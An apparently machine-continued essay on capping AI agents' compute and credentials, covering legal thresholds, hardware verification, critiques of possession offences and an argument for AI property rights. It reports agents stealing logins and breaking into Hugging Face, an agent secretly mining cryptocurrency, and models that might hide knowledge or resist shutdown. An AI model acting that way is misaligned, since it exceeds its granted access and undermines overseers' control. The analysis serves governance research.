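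The setting was also unusual, because OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, reduced their safeguards and unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. An agent booking hotel rooms has less reason to look for other people's credentials, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. But the published cases are only the ones that somebody noticed, and an agent that copied a password and never used it would be harder to notice than hundreds of agents attacking a company at once.

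METR did not investigate whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had separately documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. To estimate how often such incidents occur, companies would also need to record the runs in which an agent could have misbehaved but didn't.

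Simulations avoid part of this problem, because the tester knows how many agents had the opportunity. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This helps compare models under the same conditions, but we can't infer from it how many agents outside a simulation have credentials that their operators don't know about.

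## Counting and checking compute

Chips are easier to find than stolen passwords because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity, and generate bills when rented. But "How much compute does this agent have?" can mean three different things.

Suppose the travel company runs its booking agent on an open-weight model and rented chips. Someone who asks about the agent's compute could mean:

- its training compute, the arithmetic operations that the developer spent on training the model, perhaps 10^25;
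- its running compute, the chips that the system is using now, perhaps 10;
- its obtainable compute, the chip-hours that the system could get with its money, accounts and skills.

Training compute is a fact about a model's history, so it doesn't change with how the model is used. If the travel company ends its lease, the agent's running compute falls to zero, but its training compute is still 10^25. The figure is the same whether the weights are archived in a file or running as a thousand copies. An agent therefore doesn't possess its training compute in any useful sense, yet most legal thresholds are based on training compute.

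### What the legal thresholds count

As of July 2026, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The law then classes the model as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The Commission can also class a model this way on other grounds, and it can change the threshold.

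California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From 2027, a state department must review the definition every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Neither law forbids training above its threshold. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it.

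A model's compute total depends on which operations the accounting rules include, as well as on how many were performed. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. The developer doesn't have to count compute for safety tests or failed experiments. It also doesn't have to count the compute that went into a "parent" model when it uses distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A distilled model's total can therefore leave out operations that produced much of its ability.

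To estimate the total, the Commission suggests the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the Commission's example. At 40% of that peak, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach 10^25, one such chip would need

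10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 790 years. A thousand of them would need about 290 days.

Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the EU's threshold.

### From thresholds to caps

Others have proposed using similar numbers as outright limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that countries ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those trained with more than 10^21. The ban covers "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use". Possession here means possession of the AI system, and training compute only determines which systems are banned. Someone who downloaded the weights of a banned model could therefore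 break the rule without having any chips.

The companion paper *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) says that a global cap would let the vast majority of AI innovation continue. But 10^24 is a low cap. It would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, and one of the Commission's examples, a model with only about a billion weights, took 6.5 × 10^23. The treaty's drafters also expected to lower the limits over time, since better algorithms would allow dangerous systems to be built with less compute.

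Anthony Aguirre proposes two limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. The first caps the total computation behind a model's output, including training and running, at 10^27 operations. The second caps speed at 10^20 operations a second, about the combined speed of 250,000 of the chips in the example above. A computation running at the maximum speed would reach the first limit in about 116 days.

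The table shows how long a thousand of the same chips would take to reach each of these figures. It includes the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

| Operations | What happens above this figure | Time for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Regulation under Miotti's treaty | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | The EU may treat the model as general-purpose | 3 days |
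| 10^24 | Ban under Miotti's treaty | 29 days |
| 10^25 | The EU presumes high-impact capabilities | 290 days |
| 10^26 | California treats the model as a frontier model | 8 years |
| 10^27 | Ban under Aguirre's proposal | 79 years |

### Ten copies with ten chips each

A cap on an agent's running compute needs different units. The travel company could limit how many chips the agent uses at once, for instance to 10, or how much compute it uses over time, for instance to 240 chip-hours a day. Ten chips running all day use 240 chip-hours, but the daily limit would also let the agent run 240 chips for one hour. That could matter if the agent were trying to get into an account before the owner changed the password. The 10-chip limit would prevent such a burst but wouldn't cap total use, which could reach 87,600 chip-hours over a year.

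The choice of unit matters more when the company runs several copies of its agent. Suppose it runs ten copies and limits each to 10 chips. Together the copies can use 100 chips, or 2,400 chip-hours a day. A hundred copies could use 1,000 chips, enough to do 10^25 operations in 290 days if the copies can share the work, without any copy exceeding its limit.

The company can fix this by capping the total number of chips used by everything that runs on its behalf. It doesn't have to decide whether the copies count as one holder or many, because it adds up their chips either way. The same problem can recur, though, if an operator divides its work between several companies or cloud accounts.

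A cap on obtainable compute has to cover chips that the agent isn't using yet. Suppose the agent has $1,000 to spend, chips rent for $2 an hour, and the cloud provider lets the account rent up to 50 at once. The money would buy 500 chip-hours. In the next five hours, however, the agent could get only 250, because the provider's limit applies first. In general, the amount that it can buy from one provider in a given time is the smaller of

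money / price and chip limit × hours.

The company can reduce how much compute an agent can buy by giving it less money or asking the provider for a lower limit. Neither step limits compute that the agent gets without paying, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That amount depends on how well the agent can break into other people's machines, so an account page can't show all the compute it could obtain. Of these limits, a cap on the compute an agent holds at one time is the easiest to check, though a worried operator would learn more from a cap on what it could obtain.

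### Why regulators like compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three practical advantages of targeting compute, drawn from earlier research: large training runs need buildings and power that others can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and compute can be expressed as a number. Few companies make the chips or run the largest sites, so a government could check a lot of compute by dealing with a few firms. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy.

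*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes a detailed legal case for training thresholds. It argues that developers can estimate training compute before they start and that others can verify it afterwards. Capability tests can only be run once the model exists, and different testers may reach different conclusions. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, but the relationship is loose, so the article recommends using a threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

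That seems right, and it is a reason not to use training compute as a hard cap. When a threshold wrongly applies to a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would prevent anyone from using the model.

Any fixed number becomes outdated partly because algorithms improve. The article cites estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, the four doublings would let a developer get the results of 10^25 operations with about 6 × 10^23. The thousand chips would then need 18 days instead of 290. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply. Many methods help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some help more than a twentyfold increase would.

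Specialised models may never come near a compute threshold. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers had it search for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands in less than six hours.

A developer might also try to hide a large training run by spreading it over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips and has more trouble keeping them off a register. But newer methods can combine different kinds of chip in one training run. The developer could therefore add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and cross a threshold without the regulator noticing.

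The most serious gap for agents is that training thresholds leave out the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU, US and British rules and finds no obligation tied to running compute. It gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training if the model had to answer in one pass. A model trained with 10^24 operations might reach the same ability by reasoning for longer or making more attempts, which can turn a small chance of success into a large one. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the smaller model would be a factor of ten below the EU's threshold and a factor of a hundred below California's.

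This objection to counting only training compute makes a cap on running compute more attractive. But developers keep finding ways to fit capable models onto small, cheap machines, which weakens such a cap because an agent that can work on a laptop doesn't need a data centre that an inspector could visit.

### Checking who used the chips

A regulator enforcing a cap could use several kinds of evidence, which differ in how closely they connect compute to an AI system.

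| Check | What it can show | Whose use it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and customer records | Chip-hours and type of chip | The customer |
| Chip register | Who has each chip, and when it changed hands | The registered holder |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | At best, the site |
| Site inspection and power readings | How many chips are there and how hard they are working | The site |
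| Workload measurement | What kind of computing took place, and how much | The cluster or job |

Cloud bills are the most readily available evidence of compute use. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power and network traffic, and in the April study Ansari judges that a government could use these records now. A bill doesn't directly show the number of operations, because the provider may not know how efficiently the customer used the chips. For 370,000 hours on H100s, the Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations at 50% of peak speed and about 4 × 10^23 at 30%.

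Bills also don't cover chips a company owns, and no single bill shows the total a customer rents from several providers. Identity checks like those banks run on their customers would help find that total only if providers compared their records. Ansari rates these checks as near-term because the difficult part is coordination, not technology.

A register of chips could fill some of the gaps, since owners would have to report each chip they possess, transfer or scrap. It would work best for new chips, which a manufacturer can register at the factory. But it would not show who is renting a chip at a given time. In the *Henderson* comparison, the register would list the data centre but not the customer who decides what the chips do.

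Location checks can test whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have delayed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The checks are meant to catch smugglers, but they can't identify a customer who uses a chip remotely from another country.

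Inspectors could also visit the site and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Electricity meters help inspectors estimate compute use between visits. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can produce a similar reading, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

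An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can look for unexplained use. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, which can supply 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the owner can prove how it used 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 are unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 3 × 10^22 operations, so the inspector can rule out a secret training run as large as 10^25 operations without knowing how those hours were used.

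The same reasoning is much less reassuring about an agent. Those 20,000 chip-hours are enough to run ten chips for 83 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A booking agent with 10 chips is well below that scale, and so are ten copies with 100 chips between them.

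### How ready the measurements are

Measuring the work itself would give a regulator more detail. In one approach, software classifies computing jobs from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari's April study reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but on systems whose users weren't trying to disguise their jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when users do.

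Another approach is to put a meter on the chip. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. A tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chipmakers started today, most chips wouldn't have one before about 2032.

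Inspectors could attach devices to the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster, which inspectors could later compare with what the owner had declared. The method isn't designed to find computers the owner never declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the effectiveness of monitoring declared chips depends on how many of the relevant chips it covers. Inspectors could also use software to read the prompts and outputs of running models, but users or the models themselves could disguise forbidden work.

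Baker and colleagues conclude that countries could eventually check large projects in six largely independent ways, using features of the chips, devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. They expect that determined cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many employees know the secret and how loyal they are. The study is a working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, so the researchers' optimism about what will eventually be possible is a judgement about systems that mostly don't exist yet.

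Methods for monitoring and restricting models while they run are further along. In the September study, Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 such methods. These ratings assume a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable government running the models itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

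### From a customer to a particular agent

None of these checks can reliably single out one AI system without help from the operator. A cloud provider sees the travel company's ten copies as jobs on the same account. It could separate them if each copy had its own identifier, as NIST recommends for agents, and the company's software attached that identifier to every job. But the company would be supplying the identifiers, and an agent that had taken over the software could change them. A company's own staff can sometimes trace compute use back to a particular system, as the Alibaba team did when it traced the mining to its agent. But the team had training records that an outsider with only the bill would have lacked.

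If the company buys access to a model on the developer's servers, one chip may process requests from many customers at once, so no particular chips belong to the agent. The developer can count the agent's tokens instead. For many large models, the European Commission approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token, or 2 × P operations, because the weights don't have to be updated. If the model has 70 billion weights and the agent uses a million tokens a day, that comes to 1.4 × 10^17 operations a day, or about six minutes' work for one of the chips in the earlier example.

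The developer's log would show which key sent each request. If every copy has its own key, the log gives a fairly precise count for each copy, which none of the hardware checks can do. If the copies share a key, or one copy lends its key to another, the count again covers only the customer as a whole.

The records are most misleading when an agent takes compute from somebody else. While OpenAI's agents were running code on Hugging Face's machines, anyone relying on bills or power readings would have attributed the work to Hugging Face. An auditor who added up only the compute on OpenAI's own accounts would have missed it.

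## Objections to limiting what an AI system has

Limiting an AI agent's holdings might be unfair or make people less safe, even if inspectors could count every chip and password it had. Lawyers have criticised possession offences for decades, and some of their criticisms also apply to resource caps. A newer argument is that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property, which seems to be the opposite of capping what they have.

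### Stepping in before the harm

The main reason to act on possession is to intervene before harm occurs. Police who find a bomb in a garage don't have to wait for someone to set it off. Similarly, an operator who finds a stranger's login in an agent's memory can remove it before the agent uses it. OpenAI's agents shared stolen logins the day before they began breaking into Hugging Face, so an alarm triggered by outside credentials might have given the company a day's warning.

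An authority that limits what an AI system may hold also doesn't have to prove the system's intent, which is hard to determine. The Alibaba team, for example, never established why its agent had mined cryptocurrency. A rule against holding other people's logins applies whatever the agent intends.

The rule also affects harmless holders. Suppose one in 1,000 agents with an administrator's password would misuse it. A cap that takes the password away from all 1,000 stops one bad agent and restricts 999 others. Restricting 999 innocent people to stop one would be hard to defend, and critics of possession offences think governments routinely do something like this.

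### Removing dangerous people

In *Policing Possession*, Dubber (2001) argues that American authorities used possession offences to remove people they considered dangerous while appearing to punish them for acts. Police had once used vagrancy laws for this purpose, but possession offences carried much longer sentences and were less open to constitutional challenge.

Dubber counted 153 possession offences in New York, covering graffiti tools and unauthorised concert recordings as well as guns and drugs. In 1998, one in five prison or jail sentences that the state's courts imposed was for possession. Of the 106,565 possession arrests that year, 33,219 led to prison or jail, but only 295 led to a verdict by a judge or jury. Nearly everyone else who was convicted had pleaded guilty. Of the 295 verdicts, 129 (44%) were acquittals, which suggests that possession was not always as easy to prove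 as the guilty pleas imply, although defendants with good cases are also the most likely to insist on a trial.

New York's possession rules helped prosecutors by letting them presume that anyone in the same car or room as illegal drugs knowingly possessed the drugs, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Some defences also didn't apply to possession. In one of Dubber's examples, a passenger grabs a gun from under the driver's seat and shoots a carjacker in the leg. Self-defence excuses the shooting but not the unlicensed possession of the gun.

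Dubber thinks possession offences transfer an object's danger to whoever is near it. Medieval law similarly made a householder pay for harm done by his dog or axe, but only after the harm had happened. Dubber compares the modern approach to hazardous waste regulation because it aims to dispose of threats, and he says the people it disposed of were mostly poor and black. His figures show how heavily New York relied on possession offences in the 1990s, but they don't by themselves prove that the purpose was to remove undesirable people.

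### Punishing a risk

In 2011, Andrew Ashworth, an Oxford law professor, argued more narrowly that many risk-based possession offences are unfair. These offences punish someone for having a dangerous thing without proof that he meant to do harm with it. Ashworth explained in *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility* (2017) that in the standard form of a crime, a person's conduct causes a harmful result and the person is at fault. A man with a prohibited gun in his cupboard has caused no harm, but in England he can be guilty even if he thought it was an antique.

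The harm depends on a later choice that the possessor may never make. *Reassessing Actus Reus* (Ashworth, 2023) describes a trade-off in the law on attempted crimes. Letting police intervene earlier can prevent more harm, but it gives suspects less opportunity to change their minds. Possession often comes earlier than an attempt, so this concern seems to apply to it more strongly.

Ashworth makes two exceptions. He accepts offences that require proof of a further intent, such as the US offence of holding fifteen stolen card numbers with intent to defraud, and offences of failing to safeguard a dangerous object. A parent who leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach has already done something wrong, whatever the child does next.

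Another complaint is that possession is a state of affairs, whereas criminal law is supposed to punish only acts and omissions. Yaffe's *In Defense of Criminal Possession* argues that possession offences can satisfy this requirement. New York's definition suggests one way. It covers only people who knew they had the thing long enough to have been able to get rid of it, so the wrong is keeping it. This answers the complaint about acts, but not Ashworth's point that the harm is remote and may never happen.

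### When nobody goes to prison

Dubber's comparison with hazardous waste is an accusation when the threats are people, but for software without interests of its own, it is a fairly sensible description of how to manage a risk. No one gets a criminal record when the travel company deletes a stray password from its booking agent. The 999 harmless agents lose a password too, but the operators and their customers bear the loss, and an operator can ask for an exception. Ashworth's concern about changing one's mind also has little force here, because it rests on respect for a person's choices.

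The objections become strong again when the penalty falls on an operator. Suppose a legislature makes it a crime for a company's agent to hold more than ten outside credentials, and presumes that the company knows about everything on its servers. A small firm could then be convicted because its agent collected eleven logins overnight. Ashworth's second exception suggests that failing to secure the agent would be a fairer offence. Prosecutors would have to show that the firm had left its password vault open or ignored alarms, not only that its agent held too many credentials.

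These objections might also regain force if AI systems have interests. Calling a cap a technical measure wouldn't justify it, because a measure can be as burdensome as a punishment whatever its name. UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, which describes a British research project, says preventive measures of this kind need adequate justification and principled limits. English courts, for instance, can ban a person from part of a city and make breaking the ban a crime. Ashworth accepts that the risk of serious harm can sometimes justify such a ban, but says these orders should not close off central parts of normal life, such as shopping or living at home.

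If an AI system had interests, compute would be more like food than like a gun. A cap of ten chips might be a mild restriction, but a cap of zero would stop the system from doing anything. Whoever set the cap would then need evidence of danger, a reason for not choosing a higher number, and a way for the system or its representative to challenge the decision. If the system had no interests, they would only have to weigh the cap's drawbacks for people against its benefits.

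### What a model can't put down

A model can't give up knowledge the way a person can hand in an illegal gun. It can refuse to discuss a pesticide recipe, but the recipe is still in its weights. To enforce a limit on what an existing model knows, a developer has to alter the model, and the methods for doing so often suppress knowledge without removing it.

Changing a model's weights to remove knowledge may damage unrelated knowledge or behaviour. Taking away an external resource, such as a password, leaves the weights as they were, and the operator can restore the password later. A developer could keep a copy of the old weights in case something went wrong, but would then still have the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

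Governments don't normally require people to forget things. A state can forbid a chemist to make a poison or sell the recipe, and it can control who buys the ingredients. A developer could similarly filter a model's answers, limit its tools and guard its weights. These measures limit use and access rather than stored knowledge. Leaving the recipe out of the training data does limit stored knowledge without altering a finished model, but this can't be done for models that are already trained.

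If models have interests, altering a model could burden it much more than confiscating its chips. Removing a recipe from a model needn't change its goals, but researchers have found that further training on narrow material can make models broadly harmful, so a developer could not easily guarantee that only the recipe would be removed. A model that wanted to keep its abilities would also have a reason to hide what it knew. Rented chips are harder to hide because the data centre has its own records.

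### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that limiting AI systems' legal powers may itself be dangerous. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them if the systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. Companies already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the AI systems are conscious.

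This objection concerns an AI whose goals partly differ from its owner's. A company with an AI that shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The first AI therefore expects the company to shut it down or retrain it, so it has a reason to resist, and that possible resistance gives humans a reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In their example, each side gets 3,000 units of value if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

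Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help, because it already expects the worst. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Humans would have to let the AI keep more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for it. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, because otherwise they would prefer to leave the AI alone, and it would then gain by attacking. Both conditions can hold when a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999.

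Trade creates new value instead of dividing what already exists. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange gives both sides 3 units, after 1,667 exchanges each will have gained more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking. The AI needs property rights as well as contracts, because otherwise its owner could take what it earned.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
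|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The rights make peace stable, but war is stable too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, neither should keep the peace unless it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The result also depends on how much less the AI values later gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next year might discount later exchanges at least that much.

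They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This result makes the mechanism more plausible, but those voters had many other reasons to want peace, and an AI might have none of them.

### Property under a cap

A strict cap conflicts with this proposal most directly over compute. In the vaccine example, the AI is meant to earn a little more compute with each exchange. If a cap let the AI benefit from only 500 exchanges, peaceful trade would be worth 1,500 units to it, far less than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

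A defender of caps can reply that the 5,000 an AI would gain by attacking isn't fixed. An AI with ten chips and no outside credentials has little chance of winning a conflict, and if attacking would gain it less than 3,000, it does better to leave peaceful humans alone, even without any rights. Property could also fund an attack, because an AI with money can rent more chips. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but they expect the rights to do more good than harm wherever the rights have any effect. That expectation depends on trade remaining more valuable than conquest. *Beyond Control*, a forum post in favour of AI rights, raises a moral version of the objection: we don't give thieves property rights in what they steal just because they managed to steal it. It answers that governments would bargain with thieves as powerful as themselves.

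A cap protects people only while they can enforce it. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and away from each other, and it failed at both. An AI that expects to be deleted anyway loses nothing by trying to escape its limits, whereas an AI with savings could lose its savings. This objection becomes stronger as AI systems become harder to contain. It is much weaker for a booking agent that the travel company can switch off, where a simple cap seems better.

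A limited right to hold property could combine the two approaches. For example, an AI might keep up to $1,000 in an account and earn more as it spent the money. The limit would apply to its balance, not its lifetime earnings, so it could keep trading indefinitely. It could buy computing time, but only from providers that enforced a separate limit on chips, and it could not own credentials for other people's systems. Salib and Goldstein themselves expect that AI systems with rights could face penalties for "self-empowerment", so a cap could be one of the duties that came with the property.

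Such a right would be difficult to design. If the operator could empty the account whenever it liked, the AI would again have nothing to lose, so a court or an independent trustee would have to decide when to take the money. A low limit would also be a weak deterrent. If the authorities catch half of all violations and can take at most $1,000, the expected penalty is at most $500, which won't deter an AI from a violation worth more than that to it. The limit would have to cover all of an AI's copies together, as with a cap on chips. States such as Tennessee would also have to amend their laws against AI personhood before a system could own any money.
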